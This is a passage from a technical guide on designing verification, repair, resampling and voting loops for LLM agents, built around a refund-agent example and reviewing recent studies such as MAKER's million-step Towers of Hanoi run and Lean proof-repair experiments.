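| The diagnostic | The model learns which rule it broke | The message may mean little without the output it describes |
| The failed output | The model can keep the parts that were right | The model may copy the parts that were wrong |
| Both | The model can make a small correction | Copying, and a longer prompt |
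| All previous attempts and diagnostics | The model can avoid repeating itself | The cost grows with every attempt |

*Veritas* (2026), a harness in which models write verifiers for agent tasks, allows the model one repair, and only after a crash or a missing signal. The harness adds the diagnostic to the model's instructions and keeps the original verifier if the repair fails, which makes sense because a flawed verifier may be better than none. The refund agent should instead discard a rejected refund, then ask the customer a question or pass the case to an employee.

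### Why success flattens even when nothing is learned

Suppose half of an agent's tasks succeed 80% of the time per attempt and the other half 5%. Each attempt is independent, and a perfect verifier recognises success. The average at the first attempt is 42.5%, the same as if every task succeeded 42.5% of the time, but the totals soon diverge:

| Attempts allowed | Half at 80%, half at 5% | Every task at 42.5% |
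|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 99.6% |

In the mixed case, the second attempt solves 18.0% of the remaining tasks and the third only 8.2%. The rate falls because the agent has already solved most of the easy tasks, not because it has become worse at any task.

A curve that rises steeply and then flattens does not show whether error messages help, because independent attempts, with no information carried from one to the next, produce the same shape.

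### How much each repair adds

Most harnesses fix the number of repairs at three or five. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits by running several existing programming tools with up to ten repairs, using three inexpensive models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The table shows how much each repair increased the share of completed tasks, relative to the step before. The last row gives the same calculation for the mixed tasks above.

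| Tool and task | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chat, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
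| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only in the feedback | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Independent attempts at the mixed tasks | 24.4% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the gain. This is a reasonable guide to when further repairs stop being worthwhile, but they did not test resampling, so it does not show that the error messages caused the gain. Gains with the real tools level off even faster than gains from independent attempts. The remaining tasks may have been almost impossible for these models, or the models may have kept making the same repair.

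The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows differ only in whether the first prompt included the tests that the program had to pass. Without those tests, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold, largely because the model was seeing the requirements for the first time. An engineer who sees a jump like this should look for information to move into the first prompt.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let seven models repair their solutions to short Python problems up to four times. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Some of the gain came from correcting failures caused by the harness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer HumanEval problems at the first attempt than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because the harness sometimes failed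 to separate Pro's code from its reasoning.

How often the models repaired an error depended heavily on its type. On HumanEval, they eventually repaired about 77% of errors involving an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of cases where the program ran but gave the wrong result. The message for an undefined name identifies the problem, while a failed test shows only that something is wrong.

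Arimbur also varied the repair prompt. After two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B had gained 12.2 points with a prompt to reason through the error first, and 6.7 points with a prompt only to correct the function. Some of this difference may be noise, because the model's first-attempt score also varied between these runs, from 81.1% to 84.1%, and the repair prompt cannot affect a first attempt.

### The equal-budget question

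A repair uses computation that could instead go to a fresh attempt. Olausson and colleagues focused on this comparison in their 2023 paper, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. According to Li and Li, they found that once the computation used for repair is counted, its gains are modest, vary between models and tasks, and can often be matched by resampling. Arimbur adds that GPT-4 benefited from repair in that study, but weaker models often did not improve.

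Arimbur repeated the comparison with newer models on HumanEval's 164 problems:

| Model | Repair, up to 5 attempts | Tokens | Resampling, 5 attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens and becomes more competitive as models improve. The second conclusion rests on small differences, such as the 70B model's four-problem advantage. The repair runs also always chose the most probable token, while the resampling runs drew tokens at random.

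The token comparison is misleading because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling always drew five samples per problem. The 70B model therefore made only 236 calls with repair but 820 with resampling, most of them on problems it could already solve. The average repair call used about 475 tokens and the average resampling call about 280, so resampling would probably have used fewer tokens than repair if it had also stopped at the first success.

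### Listing the alternatives in the message

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) studied what a rejection message should contain. The harness, VeriHarness, gave two small open models 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms and a two-step goal. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran it from the start of the game. If a command was inadmissible, the model received a message and could write a new plan, with at most four calls per game.

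In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The shortest error message marked this command only as inadmissible. The fullest gave the command, its location in the plan and up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, including taking the spork. The model then replaced the faulty command and won.

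| Message after a rejection | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, games won | Llama 3.1 8B, games won |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed value and admissible commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Compared with the original message, the labelled version raised success by 44 points for Qwen (95% confidence interval 28 to 60) and 42 points for Llama (28 to 56). Most of the gain came from the list of admissible commands. The location and the observed value added little on their own. Success was about the same whether the full information came as prose or as labelled fields, though the labelled version needed somewhat fewer calls.

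An error message that lists the admissible commands gives the model the closed action space at the point where its plan failed. The model had to write the whole plan in advance, so it did not know which commands would be admissible after the first one. A refund agent that acts one step at a time can have the list in its first prompt, and if the harness also enforces the list, this kind of message adds little.

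The list also made further attempts more useful. On 15 of the games, Ray and Goyal varied the call limit from two to eight. With the original message, Llama won two games whether it had four calls or eight. With the full message, it won five games with two calls, nine with four and eleven with six or eight.

These experiments compared error messages that included alternatives with vaguer ones. The messages with alternatives worked much better, but without a resampling baseline, the experiments don't show that either kind is better than a fresh attempt. Another limit appeared in a small experiment on 15 programming problems, where Qwen passed the visible test every time and so never received a message, even for the one program that later failed a hidden test.

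### When the failed attempt does harm

Li and Li separated the parts of a repair prompt more thoroughly. They had models complete proofs in Lean, a language whose checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its extended reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in proofs. They used problems that Qwen rarely solved at the first attempt.

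For each problem, they chose one failed proof by the same model and kept it fixed while varying the prompt. They sampled four independent answers to each version of the prompt. The table shows how many problems the model solved at least once. Every prompt below the second row also included a statement that the model had tried before and failed.

| Prompt | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
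|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 15 | 29 |
| Problem and the instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| As above, with notice of the failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the correct diagnostic | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and a random diagnostic from another problem | 39 | 32 |
| Notice and a similar diagnostic from another problem | 47 | 32 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and correct diagnostic | 40 | 12 |
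| Notice, failed proof and a random diagnostic from another problem | 26 | 16 |
| Notice, failed proof and a similar diagnostic from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and another problem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Showing a model its own failed proof lowered the share of problems it solved by 9.0 percentage points for Qwen (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 15.6) and 15.3 for DeepSeek-Prover (9.5 to 21.9), compared with only telling it that the proof had failed. Showing a failed proof of a different problem did no clear harm, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop. Copying might explain it, though the experiment does not prove this. Qwen repeated its own failed proof word for word in 16.6% of its answers and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%, even though the prompt said that the proof had failed.

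Adding the correct diagnostic beside the failed proof raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40, a gain of 13.2 points (7.2 to 19.2). A diagnostic from another problem helped much less, so Qwen was using the content of the message. DeepSeek-Prover had no similar gain. Without the failed proof in the prompt, correct diagnostics had no clear advantage over wrong ones for either model.

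Most of Qwen's improvement with the diagnostic came on the 50 of 167 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version. On these, the diagnostic raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose only from 10 to 15, a difference that could be chance. Fresh attempts with the plain instruction did better than the diagnostic on the 50 Lean 3 problems, solving 31.

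DeepSeek-Prover often used names that the library's developers have changed since the version it was originally tested with. The checker reported these names as unknown without giving the new ones. Li and Li suggest that this may partly explain why diagnostics did not help. This would fit Ray and Goyal's result that an error's location was of little use without the alternatives.

Neither model did better with the complete repair prompt than with the plain instruction. The difference was −3.0 points for Qwen (−8.4 to +2.4) and −16.1 points for DeepSeek-Prover (−22.6 to −10.2). Small changes in wording could matter as much as the diagnostic. With a sentence of random words before the instruction, Qwen solved between 42 and 49 problems, depending on the words. Comparing repair with a badly worded first prompt can therefore make repair look better than it is.

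### Sixty-four attempts

A second experiment let the attempts accumulate. Each model worked on 11 problems, with ten runs per problem and up to 64 attempts per run. When the history grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest attempts.

| What the model saw of earlier attempts | Qwen, runs solved | DeepSeek-Prover, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
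| Failed proofs and correct diagnostics | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and similar diagnostics from other problems | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Correct diagnostics only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Similar diagnostics from other problems only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

The figures in the first row are estimates from 640 fresh attempts at each problem. When Qwen could see its failed proofs, correct diagnostics again helped, raising its score by 21.8 points (10.9 to 32.7). Full repair still scored 18.3 points lower than fresh attempts, but the interval ran from −41.8 to +5.3, so Li and Li could not establish a difference. For DeepSeek-Prover, repair was clearly worse than fresh attempts, by 50.7 points (34.5 to 66.4). DeepSeek-Prover's high score with wrong diagnostics probably means little, since a stricter test did not confirm that wrong diagnostics were better than correct ones.

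After four attempts, Qwen did about as well with repair (25.5%) as with fresh attempts (23.8%). Repair then fell behind. In the runs with both failed proofs and diagnostics, 65.7% of Qwen's attempts repeated an earlier proof exactly. Without the failed proofs, exact repeats almost disappeared.

Comparing the methods by number of attempts also makes repair look better than it is, because each repair prompt contains the history and so a repair uses more tokens in total. On Qwen, an average repair attempt used 9,144 input tokens and 1,640 output tokens, compared with 115 and 2,696 for a fresh attempt. Qwen could make almost four fresh attempts with the tokens used for one repair, and DeepSeek-Prover could make about 17. If each fresh attempt has a 10% chance of success, four attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one success, so a repair would need roughly a one-in-three chance to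 match them.

| Tokens allowed per run | Repair minus fresh attempts, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 200,000 in total | −25.9 | −50.4 to −2.4 |
| Qwen, 20,000 output tokens | −0.4 | −19.2 to +17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, 200,000 in total | −73.5 | −89.8 to −53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, 5,000 output tokens | −28.2 | −43.0 to −15.2 |

Repair had no advantage even when only output tokens were counted, the method that most favors it. Qwen's deficit at 200,000 total tokens is less certain than its interval suggests, because an exact test on the 11 problems gave a p-value of 0.066.

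These problems were hard, the models were fairly small, and the harness showed them raw failures. Li and Li cite work by Requena and colleagues in which repeatedly refining proofs was cheaper and took fewer attempts than generating new ones. The system in that work used frontier models, searched the library for useful results and managed what stayed in the prompt. Both findings may be right, since a carefully designed history could help even if a series of raw failed proofs does not.

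### Stronger models and more helpful compilers

In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 77 classical algorithms and prove them correct. The models worked in three languages, Lean, Dafny and Verus, and had up to 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate nearly tripled over those rounds, to 55.8%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds.

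The researchers also compared repair with the same number of independent attempts for GPT-OSS-120B. Repair did not do significantly better in any of the three languages, and long chains of repairs often did worse. Gemini's improvement is encouraging, but they did not run this comparison for it, and independent attempts would also triple the pass rate if 56% of the problems had a one-in-three chance of success per attempt and the rest had none. Gemini's Dafny score also fell to 40.3% of the problems after a language model removed solutions that cheated or used the wrong algorithm, and more attempts give such solutions more chances to pass.

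The kind of feedback probably matters too. In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the logic. In Verus, these errors persisted throughout, and in Lean the model often cited theorems that do not exist.

Repair's best result so far is in code translation. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, translate programs from C to Rust. Their harness runs the Rust compiler as the model writes, after each statement or larger unit. If the compiler reports an error, the harness deletes the faulty part, adds the error message to the prompt and has the model continue from the last version that passed. If the same message returns, the harness deletes a larger part, such as the whole function. After repeated failures it stops, and an outer loop starts another round with the remaining messages.

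On 200 programs, this repair method produced code that compiled in 84.5% of cases. The best of 32 fresh attempts compiled in only 44.5%, and even eight fresh attempts used more tokens than the repair method. On a similar task, adding types to JavaScript programs, the repair method reached 50.0%, while fresh attempts stayed at 7.0% however many the model made, apparently because it made the same kind of mistake each time.

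Zhou and colleagues also tested the compiler's messages separately, on 100 C programs with the same token budget. Without the messages during writing, the share that compiled fell from 85% to 74%. The outer loop still used the messages, so the drop may understate their value. Always deleting just one statement gave only 79%, because a mistake can lie well before the place where the compiler detects it. For example, the compiler may report that a program changes a fixed value, when the mistake is the earlier line that declared it fixed.

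However, compiling is a weak standard. When the researchers ran the translated programs on test inputs, only 10% of those produced with the messages behaved like the originals, compared with 8% of those produced without them. Across the full set of 300 programs, the figures were 8.3% for the new method and 9.3% for ordinary repair after each complete translation. The compiler's messages helped the model write code that compiled, but they gave it no information about what the program should do, and neither did anything else in the loop.

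This does not contradict the Lean results. A translated program with one wrong line may be mostly sound, so starting again discards good work, but a failed proof may rest on an idea that cannot succeed, and keeping it then hinders the next attempt. This explanation is plausible, but no single experiment has tested it, and the studies also differ in their models, tasks and harnesses.

### Choosing the next attempt

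| Situation | What to try next | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier can list what it would accept | Repair, with the list in the message | Two small open models in short text games, with no resampling for comparison |
| Most of a long output passes, and the message points to the fault | Remove the faulty part and repair from there | Mainly a 4-billion-parameter open model, judged on whether its code compiles |
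| The verifier gives little more than a refusal | Resample, without showing the failed output | Two open models on difficult proofs |
| The model repeats a rejected output | Remove it from the prompt and start afresh | The same two models |
| The model is much stronger | Compare both methods at equal cost | Gemini 3 Flash improved over 15 repairs, but nobody compared this with resampling |

For the refund agent, "invalid refund" is a poor message. A better one would be "The shop has not delivered the toaster in this order. You can refund the kettle, ask the customer a question or choose 'none of these'." It identifies the problem and lists the alternatives, including those that leave the shop's records unchanged.

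A specific message can also do damage. If the verifier wrongly uses the list price, the message "expected £40" will lead the model to the wrong refund. During testing, a message can give away the solution. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026) warns about benchmark tools that put the hidden answer where the agent can read it and then reward the agent for reading it. A repair after such a message shows only that the agent can read the answer.

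A sensible starting rule would be to allow one repair if the error message lists alternatives, then one fresh attempt, and then pass the request to an employee. To test this rule on its own requests, the shop could randomly assign rejected proposals to repair or resampling, give both methods the same token budget, and have employees judge the results without knowing which method produced them. It would need about 290 rejected proposals for each method to reliably detect a difference between 70% and 80% success.

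## Dividing a long procedure into single steps

The refund agent follows the same ten steps every time, so the model does not have to plan them. The harness can request one step at a time, and can request the same step several times before acting. In November 2025, Cognizant's AI Lab and UT Austin applied this idea in MAKER, a system that used a small language model to solve a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The approach relies on conditions that many real procedures do not meet.

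### How MAKER works

The puzzle was Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) recalls an Apple study in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, using three measures:

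1. Each model call covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model answers with its move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call.
2. The harness samples answers to the same prompt until one answer has k more votes than any other.
3. If an answer is malformed or too long, the harness discards it and samples another.

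Starting each step with a fresh prompt keeps confused reasoning out of later steps. But if a wrong position wins a vote, every later call starts from it, and nothing in the prompt reveals the mistake.

### The chance that the right answer wins

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability is:

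p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If the steps are independent, the chance that all s of them succeed is this probability to the power s. With p = 0.99, the 20-disk puzzle gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

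Each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of seven would give a 99% chance of completing a trillion steps.

With the closed action space, the refund agent is right 93.75% of the time, or 15 times for every mistake. If each step is sampled until one answer leads by k = 3 votes, the odds that the right answer wins are 15³ = 3,375 to one. Each step is then right 99.97% of the time, and all ten are right in 99.7% of requests, compared with 52.4% without voting. A vote takes k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1) samples on average, where p is the chance that a single sample is right and P is the chance that the right answer wins the vote. Here that is 3.4 samples per step, or about 34 model calls per request instead of ten.

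The harness can count votes only if it can detect when two answers are the same. This is easy when the model chooses from a list of actions, but two samples of a message to the customer will rarely match word for word. The 99.7% figure therefore depends on the harness having some way to compare messages too.

The MAKER paper also uses the formula to argue for one step per call. If a call covers m steps, the model writes the whole sequence correctly with probability p^m. The incorrect samples are spread over many different sequences, so they add to the cost without helping any answer win. With p = 0.99 and a 90% target for the million-step puzzle, the cost formula predicts that ten steps per call would cost 9% more than one, a hundred about twice as much, and a thousand about 17,000 times as much. The formula assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of steps, but the model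 also has to process the prompt on every call. If the prompt contains a long refund policy, putting a few steps in each call could be cheaper.

### A million moves without an error

The strategy determines one correct move in every position, so the researchers could score models on a random sample of steps before paying for a full run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and calculated that k = 3 would be enough for a 95% chance of success. The formula gives this result only if the per-step error rate is at most about 0.36%.

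They estimated the total cost by multiplying the price of a sample by the number of steps and by k/(v(2p − 1)), where v is the share of answers that the harness keeps. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but its hosting service was less reliable.

For each move, the first sample used a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose the most probable token, and later samples used 0.1 to allow slight variation. Each answer could be at most 750 tokens long. The run needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Most moves needed only three, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each further round. One move took 18 rounds. The finished solution had no errors.

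A single successful run cannot confirm a 95% success rate, since a system with a 34% chance of success could also have produced one. The vote counts are better evidence because they roughly match the predicted pattern over a million separate votes.

In the 18-round vote, two wrong answers competed with the right one. In the published samples, both were moves of disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2, apparently because the model had read the list of disks from the wrong end. That is illegal, so a simple rule check would have rejected both answers without a vote.

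### Discarding suspicious answers

About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around 0.1% of shorter ones. Early in one long answer, the model treated a disk underneath another as movable. It then found three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of moves that failed repeatedly. If errors were independent, at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle should have received wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The actual number was much higher when the harness kept long answers and repaired malformed ones, and discarding both kinds reduced it.

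Repairing a missing bracket may therefore save an answer that the harness should discard. Constrained decoding could hide the same warning sign by forcing a wrong answer into the correct format. But these results come from one model and one puzzle. Before copying the rule, the shop should check whether the refund agent's malformed or unusually long answers are wrong more often.

Besides checking the format, MAKER's parser acted as a small external verifier by rejecting any position that did not contain all 20 disks exactly once.

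### What the puzzle supplied in advance

The prompt contained a complete strategy that a short program could follow perfectly. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

A few months before MAKER appeared, Brooker (2025) considered in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* whether language models can play Towers of Hanoi at scale. He finds the question scientifically interesting, but thinks it matters more whether systems built with language models can do so. He had asked Kiro, a programming tool, to build the game. For a procedure this exact, it makes more sense to ask a model to write the program once than to call the model three million times.

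MAKER's developers say they put the strategy in the prompt to separate carrying out clear instructions from working out what to do. They add that language models often suggest the same strategy when the prompt does not contain one. The puzzle suited them because they knew the right answer to every step and could easily measure error rates. This would be harder in a shop, where employees would have to label a sample of past requests. Cognizant describes planning, idea generation and verification as the next step.

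In a preliminary experiment, the developers let the model split multiplication problems into parts itself and vote on each split. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but the result is limited to a task with exact answers and well-known methods.

Towers of Hanoi also suits voting, which is good at removing random errors, because its steps are so similar. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version with randomly labelled disks and found that accuracy fell with length as expected if small random errors were accumulating.

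### When the wrong answer is the most popular

Voting finds the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a majority vote will almost certainly be wrong with enough samples.

The right answer can win without a majority of the votes. If it has a 40% chance on each sample and six wrong answers have 10% each, it wins by three votes (k = 3) at least 91% of the time. But for the customer with the confusing description, the refund agent finds the right item only 5% of the time. If it picks the same wrong item the other 95% of the time, the right item wins only one in 6,860 rounds of voting, so a single sample would be more likely to be right.

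An average error rate can hide such a step. Suppose the refund agent is right 99% of the time at nine steps and 46.5% at the tenth, where one wrong answer is slightly more likely than the right one. Its average accuracy is still 93.75%, but with k = 3 it completes only 39.6% of requests, compared with the 99.7% calculated above and the 42.5% it would complete without voting.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps n red checkers with n blue ones along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy and the model made one move per call. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, including by their own method, LEAD.

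| Model and checkers of each colour | One sample per move | Voting with k = 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The puzzle with 12 checkers of each colour takes only 168 moves, but o4-mini got some of them wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes could not correct these errors because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

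LEAD first samples several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, once from the current position and once from the previous one. The harness then chooses the next move by a vote among the moves these predictions imply. This helps because a model sometimes gets a hard move right when it starts from an earlier position. With 12 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 4.4 times as many tokens as ordinary voting for o4-mini. Samples can also agree on a wrong move. With 17 checkers of each colour, this happened so often with GPT-5.2 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial samples to 70.

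Their voting baseline left out MAKER's rule for discarding answers, which may have made an important difference. On two of its hardest moves, o4-mini's main error was leaving one checker out of a long row, which made the board too short. A length check like MAKER's check for missing disks would have rejected those boards. The result is strong evidence against relying on votes alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

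Most errors in Checkers Jumping came from writing out the new board rather than choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé banned external tools to study the models' own abilities, but an engineer could let ordinary code update the board. The refund agent already works this way, since the shop's database keeps the records and the model only chooses the action.

### How much another vote is worth

If samples tend to fail on the same cases, each one adds less information. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes among N samples:

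p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N correlated samples have the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two samples' correctness. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates. At 0.1, a thousand are equivalent to about ten, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

These numbers can understate how well voting works. If a model is right 99% of the time on some steps and 80% on others, its errors are correlated across steps, but enough votes will still give the right answer on all of them. *Odds Law* proves that the error that more votes cannot remove equals the share of situations in which a voter is right less than half the time. An engineer should therefore look for individual steps where the model usually fails, because an average correlation does not show how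 many there are.

MAKER ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps to look for repeated failures, and no step failed both times. This is reassuring, but a sample of that size can miss rare problems. If 0.03% of steps failed in both runs, or more than 300 in the whole puzzle, the sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them.

They suggest rewording the prompt between samples to make errors less alike. *Model Capability Dominates* tested a similar idea in competition mathematics by giving each voter a different reasoning strategy, and concluded that it does not work. Using several models may be more promising, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves.

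Even different models often make the same mistakes, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and the ones that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect verifier could have found the right answer to many questions that the vote got wrong. A vote among only the strongest models might have done better than a vote among all 15.

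*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that come without a list of steps. It divides a task into a tree of small actions, gives each action to several different models, groups answers with similar meanings and takes the majority. The goal is at most 3.4 errors per million actions. The paper's formula for the whole task assumes that actions fail independently. In theory, the refund agent could meet this goal with k = 5, which gives 1.3 errors per million steps. But if the errors were concentrated at one step, as in the earlier example with the same average accuracy, the agent would still fail about two thirds of requests.

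The required lead can also depend on how much harm a mistake does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose thresholds when false acceptances and false rejections do different amounts of harm, and showed that correlation between voters can change the best threshold. A shop should therefore set its thresholds from recorded votes on cases with known answers, rather than from the formula alone.

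### Steps with a real verifier

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy", as opposed to a deterministic check. The votes come from the same model and use the same information, so they are not an external verifier. If a step has a verifier that is sound and complete, one correct sample is enough, even if every other sample is wrong.

The table compares the two approaches for the refund agent, assuming a single wrong answer in the votes and unlimited resampling with the verifiers. As in the earlier calculations, the imperfect verifier accepts 98% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones.

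| Method | Ordinary step, 93.75% right per sample | Confusing purchase, 5% right per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Voting with k = 3 | 99.97% right, 3.4 samples | 0.01% right, 3.3 samples |
| Imperfect verifier | 98.66% right, 1.1 samples | 20.5% right, 4.2 samples |
| Sound and complete verifier | 100% right, 1.1 samples | 100% right, 20 samples |

Voting is more accurate than the imperfect verifier at an ordinary step, but it takes about three times as many samples. At the confusing purchase, voting makes the agent worse.

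Combining voting with a verifier can work better than either alone, because a verifier that cannot identify the right answer may still rule out the most common wrong one. Suppose a customer wants a refund for her kettle. The agent chooses the kettle 30% of the time, a toaster 50%, and each of four other items 5%. With k = 3, the kettle wins the voting at most 18% of the time. If the shop's records show that the toaster has not arrived, the harness can discard every vote for it. The kettle then receives 60% of the remaining votes, against 10% for each of the other items, and wins at least 98% of the time.

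For the refund agent, ordinary code can check the delivery date and calculate the amount, so voting on these would waste money. Voting is more useful for finding the item the customer means, provided that the harness limits the number of samples. With k = 3, about one ordinary step in 180 is still undecided after seven samples, compared with 42% of steps where two answers are equally likely. If a vote is undecided at that point, the harness should have the agent ask the customer which item she means.

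## Turning a hard question into sub-questions that can be checked

Voting and database lookups suit steps whose answers are short and easy to compare. The question "Is this customer entitled to a refund?" also has a short answer, but the shop's database does not contain it, and an employee who sees only the agent's "yes" cannot tell whether it is right. Dividing the question into smaller ones can make the answer easier to check.

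Division helps when three conditions hold:

- A reliable check exists for each sub-answer.
- The sub-answers together imply the answer to the whole question.
- A reliable check can confirm that they do.

Splitting a hard question into sub-questions that nobody can check gives the harness several doubtful answers instead of one. Even if every sub-answer is correct, the conclusion can be wrong when the sub-answers do not imply it, and nobody will notice without a check on that implication.

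### Is this customer entitled to a refund?

Suppose the shop refunds damaged items if the customer paid for the item, it belongs to a category that the policy covers, and she asks within the time limit. The agent can then answer five smaller questions, with these assumed accuracies:

| Sub-question | Source of the answer | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| When did she buy the item? | Order record | 99% |
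| What is the time limit for this item? | Refund policy | 99% |
| Does the policy cover its category? | Product catalogue | 99% |
| Did she pay for it? | Payment record | 99% |
| Was it damaged on arrival? | Her own account, perhaps a photo | 80% |

If the errors are independent, all five answers are right 0.99^4 × 0.80 = 76.8% of the time. If they are not, the figure is still between 76% and 80%.

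Dividing the question shows where the doubt lies, though it doesn't remove it. Perfect lookups would raise the 76.8% only to 80%, while answering the damage question correctly 90% of the time would raise it to 86.5%. The harness should therefore ask for a photo or the courier's report instead of checking the purchase date again.

Dividing the damage question further may not help, because the sub-questions can be checkable without their answers implying the answer to the original question. A trained model can check whether a photo shows a crack, and code can read the date in the image file. But the customer may have dropped the kettle after it arrived, so these checks don't establish that it arrived cracked.

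A refusal needs less evidence than an approval because one unmet condition is enough. If the time limit has passed, the damage no longer matters, and the agent's "no" is right as long as it has the right date and the right limit. It has both 98% of the time. It makes sense to start with the questions that take the least work and stop at the first clear "no".

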